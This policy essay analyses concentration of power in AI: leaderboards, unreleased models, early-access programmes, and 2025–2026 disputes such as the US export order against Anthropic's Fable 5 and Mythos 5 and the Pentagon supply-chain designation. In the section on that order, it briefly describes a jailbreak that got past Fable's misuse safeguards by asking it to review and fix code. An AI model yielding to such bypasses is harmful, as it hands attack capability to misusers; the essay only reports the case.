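Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking and had asked the operators why its model appeared so rarely. The operators had promised in December 2024 to show models at consistent rates. They rejected the paper's claim of unfairness, replying that developers may choose to submit different numbers of models for testing and that this does not make the treatment of any developer unfair. The figures on data may have changed since April 2025, but publishing only the best of several scores will inflate any ranking that allows it.

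### Two developers with the same score

Even a perfectly fair ranking would show little about power. Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, could differ in power even if their best public models had the same score.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Public score | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Best unreleased model | 1,550 | None better than its public model |
| Data centres | Its own | Rented from a cloud company with a rival model |
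| Copies running at once | 2 million | 100,000 |
| Who gets new models early | Banks and ministries that Alder chooses | Nobody |
| Role in government | Its model processes tax returns | None |

A shop choosing a chatbot has no reason to prefer either company. But Alder could assign a tenth of its copies to its own research, which would be twice as many as Birch runs in total, and they would be copies of a better model. Ministers would also have to take Alder's complaints about a new law seriously, because the tax office might be unable to pay refunds if Alder suspended its service. Birch has less leverage, since most of its customers could switch to Alder, and its cloud company might cut it off.

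### Models that only their developer can use

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the public between February and June 2026, so a ranking published in March would not have included it. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post.

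A developer that withholds a model loses sales, but its staff can still use the model, including to build the next one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A developer's lead may therefore grow before outsiders learn of it.

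On 30 November Amodei announced an experiment to slow this down. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for work on safety and security. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and wants Congress to impose it on every leading developer.

The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days gives up

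w × (s − 1)

days of progress at the old pace. If the new model made research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait would cost Anthropic a week of progress, and a 90-day wait would cost it a month and a half. METR's figure measures the benefit of AI help in general, so a single new model probably adds less than that.

Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check any of these dates and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

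Outside evaluators could provide a better check. With the employee-like access Amodei proposed in September, they could see whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In December six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The milestones the White House listed concern audits and internal controls, so the public may not learn what the auditors find.

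The American government knows more than the public about unreleased models. By May 2026 the five leading American developers had agreed to let a testing centre in the Commerce Department examine their models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has since stopped publishing its findings.

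### Glasswing, Daybreak and the "trusted partners"

Anthropic chose to release Mythos in stages, and in April offered it to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. Both models are good at finding flaws in software, and early access gives defenders time to repair them before attackers can use the same tools. The companies chose the partners themselves and often included their own large customers.

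This is a sensible way to release a dangerous tool, but it also gives the partners an advantage over their competitors. A bank that gets the model in April can repair its software two months before a bank that has to wait until June. It also has two more months to learn what else the model can do.

The US government then became involved in choosing the partners. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) invites developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. It also invites developers to choose those partners together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

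Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company said it had told the government who was taking part and did not want such restrictions to last. After an export-control order shut down Anthropic's newest models, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organisations, according to Quartz (2026).

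It is unclear whether the government or the companies now make the final decision. In July a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that future partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI's statement doesn't settle the question, because a company can tell the government who its partners are without asking for permission. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor's models shut down, so it had good reason to agree to a government request.

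The rules for joining the list are also unclear. Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies in early August but did not let them copy or photograph it, so the companies are largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. The government had still not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

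Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules and open-source developers were largely left out. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, expects the same problem among users, because researchers, small firms and civil society groups have no standing to negotiate for access. Foreign governments can lose access too. The White House for a time asked developers not to show new models to British testers before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

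Secrecy would make political favouritism hard to detect. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes a hypothetical case in which the government secretly gives the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened. A list of about 100 organisations is far from the exclusive access that Forethought considers a risk factor for coups, though anyone able to shorten the list could make access more exclusive.

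### Use, delivery and withdrawal

A model's score does not depend on how many people use it. The number of votes behind a score is also a poor guide to popularity, because Chatbot Arena's operators decide how often to show each model. Compute is a better guide, because it limits how many copies of a model a developer can run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used almost three times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025.

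Even on Chatbot Arena, the data a developer gets depends partly on who hosts its model. A developer that serves its model through its own interface receives every request that visitors send to the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer is often limited to public data, or has to ask for a 20% share of the data involving its model. Two developers whose models have equal scores can therefore have very different amounts of data for improving their next models.

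Rankings also do not show how deeply other organisations have built a model into their work. A government department that used a chatbot only to correct its letters could replace it in a day. But when American officials decided to stop using Anthropic's tools, they allowed six months for the change, according to Tom's Hardware.

A model's score also does not show who can withdraw it. De Mooy notes that when Anthropic's models were shut down for nineteen days in June, its customers discovered without warning that the government could shut off a supplier they relied on. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so a customer that has downloaded it can keep running it whatever its developer or the Chinese government decides. For a hospital choosing between Kimi K3 and an American model with the same score, this might matter more than a 50-point difference would.

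### Do other public figures fill the gap?

People who publish rankings could fairly reply that they never meant to measure power, and that leaving it out does not make a ranking misleading. Anyone interested in power can look at companies' revenue, their filings for investors and independent estimates of their chip holdings.

Anthropic's prospectus showed how much the company owes its cloud suppliers and how much of its revenue comes through them. Epoch AI's estimates show roughly which developers have the most compute. Together, these figures would be enough to tell Alder from Birch in several rows of the table.

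Filings would not reveal Alder's unreleased model, its early customers or how long the tax office would need to replace it. They describe what could affect investors, and a company that has not offered shares to the public has no prospectus. Revenue figures also leave out the copies a developer runs for itself, because nobody pays for them. If developers use more of their compute for their own research, revenue will become a worse guide to what their AI is doing.

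### What developers and governments could disclose

Each gap calls for a different kind of disclosure:

| What is hidden | What would measure it | What outsiders can find now |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased capability | The date when staff began using each new model, and its results on a fixed set of tests | Occasional statements by companies |
| Volume of use | Computing work done each month, divided between customers and the developer itself | Revenue and estimates of chips |
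| Early access | The rules for joining, the number and type of organisations, and the length of their head start | A few partners' names and rough totals |
| Control of delivery | The share of sales through each cloud company, and a list of critical public services that use the model | Some prospectuses and government contracts |
| Power to withdraw | Notice periods, a record of suspensions, and the time that large customers would need to switch | Standard terms of service and press reports |

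Existing laws require companies to disclose some of this information. American accounting rules make listed companies report when a customer provides at least 10% of their revenue, though they do not always have to name the customer. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but the state does not publish them. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public how capable its unreleased model is or who has early access to it.

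De Mooy wants the American government to publish its criteria for early access, yearly figures on the models it reviews, and prompt notice whenever it restricts one. Export rules offer a precedent for doing this without revealing secrets. For decades, the government has published which lengths of encryption key need a licence while keeping its methods of assessing products classified.

Test results for unreleased models are more sensitive, because thieves could use them to choose which model to steal and rivals could see how far behind they are. Developers could give the results to an auditor immediately and publish them a few months later. The date when staff began using a model is less sensitive and would be informative on its own. Anthropic had Mythos about four months before the public did, and its Glasswing partners had it about two months before the public.

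Developers could manipulate that date somewhat, for instance by calling a model unfinished while hundreds of employees were already using it. A rule could instead count from when the model does a set amount of work for the company, such as a given number of hours on the company's chips. An auditor could check that from the company's computer records without judging whether the model was finished.

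## When access to AI was cut off or used as pressure, 2025–2026

Several disputes over access to AI and cloud services have become public since early 2025. In most of them, officials or executives said they were protecting security or obeying the law, so working out their motives takes some care.

People who cut off access to AI may fear that someone will use it to do harm, want to punish a customer for something it has already done, or want to withhold access until the customer makes a concession. The best clue to their motive is what the customer could have done to keep its access. Removing the danger should satisfy someone who is worried about security, and a concession should satisfy someone who is using coercion, but a customer can do little about a punishment. Motives can also be mixed or change during a dispute.

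### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 adds extra safeguards against misuse to the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Anthropic had repeatedly warned that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so Fable 5's safety depended on those safeguards. Getting around them with cleverly chosen requests is called jailbreaking.

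Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon gave officials a report on the jailbreak that night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 the next afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. It did so by midnight and kept its other models running.

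Amazon's part in this attracted suspicion because Amazon rents computers to Anthropic, owns shares in it, sells its models and develops competing ones. The Decoder reported Amazon's reply that governments often ask it for security advice. It also reported that executives from other technology companies had raised concerns about Fable too. Another Fortune article (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model, though a source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback.

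The evidence so far makes it unlikely that Amazon reported the flaw to sabotage a competitor. Amazon sells Claude through its own cloud, so it lost business during the shutdown, and as a shareholder it would have been hurt by a fall in Anthropic's value. It also told Anthropic about the flaw before telling the government. But the episode shows that a cloud company can affect a rival's business without restricting the rival's cloud account. If Amazon had stopped hosting Fable, customers could still have reached it through Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, but the government could stop all of them from offering it, and no one else could.

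#### Was using a chatbot an export?

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Lawfare considered this legal framework plausible on its face. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

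It is hard to say whether a foreigner who uses a chatbot receives the technology behind it. Fable's users receive its answers, but the model's parameters stay on the provider's servers. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and the department has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Gizmodo reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

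Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the legal question remains open. Any company that receives such a letter has a strong reason to do the same, because disobeying risks penalties and a lawsuit may outlast the restriction.

#### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The government feared that hostile users would jailbreak the models and use them in cyberattacks. Anthropic itself had described the underlying model as dangerous, and many people can use a working jailbreak within hours of its publication. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument that officials should stop access first and settle the technical questions later, because a government can reverse a mistaken suspension but can't undo an attack on a hospital.

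Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It essentially involved asking Fable to read a program's code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the release, testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

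Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release a model, because nobody knows how to make one fully resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear standards and a fair process. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had known about the release in advance and had not objected.

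This reply is persuasive about process but less conclusive about the danger, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge. The order was also poorly suited to the stated danger. American criminals can jailbreak a model as easily as foreign criminals can, yet the order restricted only foreigners. It affected Americans only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups quickly.

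Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, and the order took effect within hours. The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors track goods by their serial numbers. That argument is good for open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but weaker for Fable.

#### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

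On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

Anthropic added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older, less capable model, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Some users soon complained that Fable was refusing basic biology questions and ordinary programming tasks. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to go public,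 and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models at will.

The order therefore began as a denial of access for security reasons but produced concessions. A government worried about a jailbreak would ask for better safeguards, but early access to every later frontier model goes beyond fixing one flaw. Anthropic's attitude also seems to have mattered. An American official told The Information (*Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*) that the order was specific to how the company had responded to the government's concerns, and Politico reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If officials asked first and used the order after a refusal, the order was partly coercive even if the danger was real.

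Foreign customers were in a worse position than Anthropic. Nobody had accused them of anything or asked them for a concession, so they had nothing to offer in return for access.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already in a dispute with Anthropic when Fable came out. In this case the government was both the customer and the side making threats.

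In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms of use did not allow the military to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, while negotiating over a new military AI platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable to choose targets without human involvement, and argued that surveillance laws did not anticipate what AI can do.

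The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that no supplier should have a veto. An official quoted in Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* accused Anthropic of inserting itself into the chain of command. Officials also feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

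On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without Anthropic's limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

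President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that needed time to replace it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI took over the Pentagon deal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic calls Pentagon's supply chain risk label illegal*.

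Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

#### The August ruling against the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit the relevant law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Once the military has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. The government at first warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but later dropped this claim and argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version.

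Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The two limits had been in place for years, and in that time the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the under secretary who had called Anthropic a hostile company wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

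Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a uniform manufacturer from using Claude in its accounts department.

#### The September ruling for the Pentagon

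The other case concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing military technology during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

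The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive doesn't matter. He accepted Hegseth's view that a clean break was better than a slow review of every system that used Claude. He also found that the designation resulted from the failed contract talks and not from Anthropic's public statements, since the company had made such statements for years while the Pentagon kept working with it.

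Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, which describe hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms the government disliked. Almost every cloud service can cut off customers who don't pay. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a software company with that ability might now count as a supply-chain risk because it could deny the government access.

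Differences between the two laws explain most of the conflict between the rulings, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view because it tied the designation to a contract term, but the Pentagon could have replaced a supplier without his ban on unrelated business, which supports Lin's view. The most natural reading is that the Pentagon first tried coercion and turned to punishment when that failed.

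Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao had also worried at a hearing in May that Claude was an unpredictable "black box", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models, so replacing it with OpenAI's model would not remove the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), considers such requests unlikely to succeed but thinks this one has better prospects than most because of the dissent and the conflict with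 Lin's ruling.

#### Why Anthropic could refuse

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was hardly enough to justify abandoning limits that the company considered part of its purpose. The wider boycott was a much greater threat. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the measures stood. Lin blocked them in March, and government lawyers conceded in her court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary. Anthropic says it has still lost billions in business, but demand from other customers grew so fast that investors valued the company at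 more than $900 billion by May.

The Pentagon also gave Anthropic little reason to believe that giving in would help. Trump acted before the deadline, though Amodei's public refusal may have made the timing seem unimportant. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might have secretly altered Claude even if it had signed. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have protected the company.

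Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. The company used public criticism and refused to sell Claude without the two limits. But it also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which makes its refusal close to the opposite of coercion.

### Britain's AI testers

Under voluntary agreements with developers, the UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release. It controls none of the models, so its access depends on the companies and on whether the US government objects.

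Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute, saying no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, officials had not applied it consistently, because the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

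The stated reason for the request was to check that models were secure before sharing them with partners. This is reasonable for a model that might help an attacker, but it also means that some of the most experienced testers outside the companies start looking for flaws later. At the time, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was promoting a single set of global rules for AI, which Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme". There is no public evidence that Washington asked for anything in return for access, though the timing makes it possible that the request was meant to put pressure on Burnham.

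Britain did not retaliate. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the White House, which reversed the policy in October, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name the others. When a journalist asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that people who rely on someone else's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

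Access to a model before its release is valuable only for a few weeks. A government could therefore make the institute much less useful by repeatedly delaying its access for short periods, without formally excluding it.

### Microsoft's suspensions in 2025

Disputes over older cloud services had already shown how quickly a supplier can cut off access. In February 2025 Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, because of the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. The American government wanted to punish the court and deter further investigations, and Microsoft applied the sanctions to one official.

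In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services a few days later, although neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data, sued Microsoft in Delhi and moved its email to an Indian company. Microsoft restored the services about a week after the suspension, before the court had ruled. A customer that checks only its own country's law and its supplier's may therefore miss the risk of losing a service because of sanctions imposed elsewhere.

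In September 2025, Microsoft chose to disable some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere, so Microsoft could end only its own part in the surveillance.

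Microsoft and Anthropic objected to similar uses of their technology, but Microsoft was better able to enforce its objection. The Israeli unit used services on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft could turn those services off. The Pentagon had Claude on its own secure systems, where Anthropic could neither see how people used it nor stop them, so Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract.

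### How the cases fit the conditions for coercion

The table applies the six conditions for successful coercion to four of these disputes. In the Pentagon case, the input under threat was the government's business rather than a technology.

| | Order against Fable and Mythos | Pentagon and Anthropic | British testers | Nayara Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High share | Yes: Washington had authority over everyone who supplied the models | No: the Pentagon agreement was about 2% of revenue | Yes: most leading developers are American | Yes, for email and office software |
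| Slow replacement | Yes for Anthropic; many users could switch to another model | No: other customers' demand was growing fast | Yes: a tester cannot replace the model it wants to test | Partly: it replaced its email within days |
| Ability to exclude | Yes, within hours | Partly: a court blocked the wider boycott | Yes, while the companies cooperated | Yes, within days |
| Clear demand | Not in the letter, but one emerged in negotiations | Yes: accept all lawful uses | None known | None from Microsoft |
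| Bearable cost to the sender | For nineteen days, though it alarmed allies | Doubtful: officials praised Claude and still wanted a deal | Yes, apart from the loss of British expertise | Doubtful: a lawsuit and worried customers |
| Credible promise to stop | Yes: the models returned after Anthropic's concessions | No: Trump acted before the deadline | Uncertain | Not tested |
| Result | New safeguards and early access for federal testers | Anthropic kept its limits and lost government work | Access returned after lobbying | Service returned after a lawsuit |

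The order against Fable and Mythos meets most of the conditions and produced the largest concessions. The Pentagon made the clearest demand but got nothing, because the Pentagon's promises were weak and its business was a small part of Anthropic's sales. These results fit the theory, but the table leaves out companies that quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Those suppliers may have seen no problem, or they may have kept quiet because they saw what happened to companies that objected.

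### Who held the decisive control

In June the US government made the decision and Anthropic carried it out. Lutnick had no access to the servers, so he could not have switched off Fable himself. He relied on Anthropic to comply, and it did because its offices, staff and most of its computers were within reach of American law. The order also gave Anthropic some discretion. It could have kept serving Americans if it had had a reliable way to check nationality, so the worldwide shutdown resulted partly from how the company had built its service.

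The government kept models from British testers just by asking the two companies. An informal request is quicker than an order and harder to challenge, since there may be no document to take to court. Whether companies comply depends on what they expect to happen if they refuse, and both companies had seen Fable disappear three months earlier.

Companies have more control when governments disagree about what the companies should do or have given them no instructions. No government told Microsoft to suspend services to the Israeli unit, and its decision to suspend services to Nayara depended on how cautiously it read a foreign sanctions law. In the Pentagon case, neither side could force the other. The Pentagon could run the copy of Claude it had but could not get a new version on its own terms. Compelling supply under the Defense Production Act might have changed that, but the Pentagon only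 threatened to do so.

These differences matter less to foreign customers than to the companies. A ministry in Paris could lose a service because of an American official's decision, a European sanctions list or a company executive's interpretation of the terms of service. A better contract would protect the ministry only in the last case.

### Europe's attempt to remove the kill switch

The European Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package in June 2026. Its main provision on outside control of AI, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would assess the sovereignty and security of cloud and AI systems on four levels. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, the aim is to prevent any supplier from having a "kill switch" for sensitive public work. The package also includes plans for more European data centres, chips and open-source software.

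Separate levels make sense because some public services need more protection than others. A town can manage for a month without its tennis court booking software, but a hospital cannot go that long without its patient records. Requiring the highest level for everything would make governments pay for protection that most services don't need, but the scheme would change little if officials could choose a low level to save money. The people who decide which services are sensitive will therefore have as much influence as the people who write the technical rules.

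The order against Fable made the Commission's case easier to explain. Three days later, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The council wants Europe to have enough computing power for its own developers, attract foreign engineers, and build frontier models.

The Act is still a proposal and needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law. The German Marshall Fund expects Trump to have left office before many of the package's protections take effect. Those protections would not help against a cut-off next year, but they could still be useful under the next president, who will have the same export laws.

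More seriously, the Act may deal with the wrong layer. A French ministry that had moved all its work to a European cloud with the highest rating would still have lost Fable on 12 June, because the rating does not give Europe a copy of an American model. An open-weight model running on that cloud could have taken over most office work, but perhaps not the defence of government networks. For that, the ministry would need a European frontier model or an agreement that the US government would honour.

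The other doubt is cost, because full European self-sufficiency would be very expensive. A single ministry faces an easier decision. In an invented example, a ministry pays an American cloud company €10 million a year, a European one would charge €12 million, and a month without service would cost €40 million in delayed work and emergency repairs. Switching is worth the extra €2 million if the chance of such a cut-off is above 5% a year. If a tested backup with a European company cost €500,000 a year and halved the damage, it would be worth paying for at any chance above 2.5%. Most ministries should probably start with the backup.

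Sharinee Jagtiani, a fellow at the German Marshall Fund, favours managed partnerships with several countries over isolating Europe. Such partnerships would preserve more of the savings from scale, but they depend on finding partners whose companies do not all answer to the same government. That is hard while American firms dominate chips and cloud computing.

Some targets have moved faster than the EU. The International Criminal Court said in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Office software is easier to replace than the best AI model, because documents and email have changed little in twenty years.

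Companies that use AI through a programming interface can take cheaper precautions. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to list every product that could call Fable or Mythos, including products from other suppliers, and to prepare to reroute the requests. Many companies could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept running. But Opus would also become unavailable if a later order covered all of Anthropic, and an industry-wide order would cut off other American developers' models too.

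## Whether concentration speeds up or slows down innovation

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 were about access to existing AI, but control of compute, data and routes to users also affects which models and products companies develop next. Economists have long disagreed about whether concentration speeds up or slows down innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power drive much technical progress, but Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces one the monopolist already sells.

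### What a new product is worth to its developer

Suppose a new product would be worth G to its users, and the firm that develops it could keep a share a of that value as profit. Write p for the chance that development succeeds, K for its cost, and L for the profit that the firm would lose on its older products. Development pays when

p × (a × G − L) > K

In an invented example, a new AI assistant would cost $25 million to develop and have a 50% chance of working. If it worked, it would be worth $200 million to users.

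| Firm | Share of the value it keeps | Old profit it would lose | Expected gain | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure incumbent | 50% | $60 million | $20 million | No |
| Incumbent that expects a rival to take its old profit anyway | 50% | None | $50 million | Yes |
| Newcomer that can reach customers | 30% | None | $30 million | Yes |
| Newcomer shut out of the incumbent's app store | 10% | None | $10 million | No |

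The incumbent keeps more of the value because it can sell the assistant to its existing customers. But if it feels secure, it would rather protect its old product, and if it can also shut out the newcomer, nobody develops the assistant.

Large firms can also afford to fail more often. A start-up whose only project has a 10% chance of success will probably go out of business, while a company that pays for twenty such projects has an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

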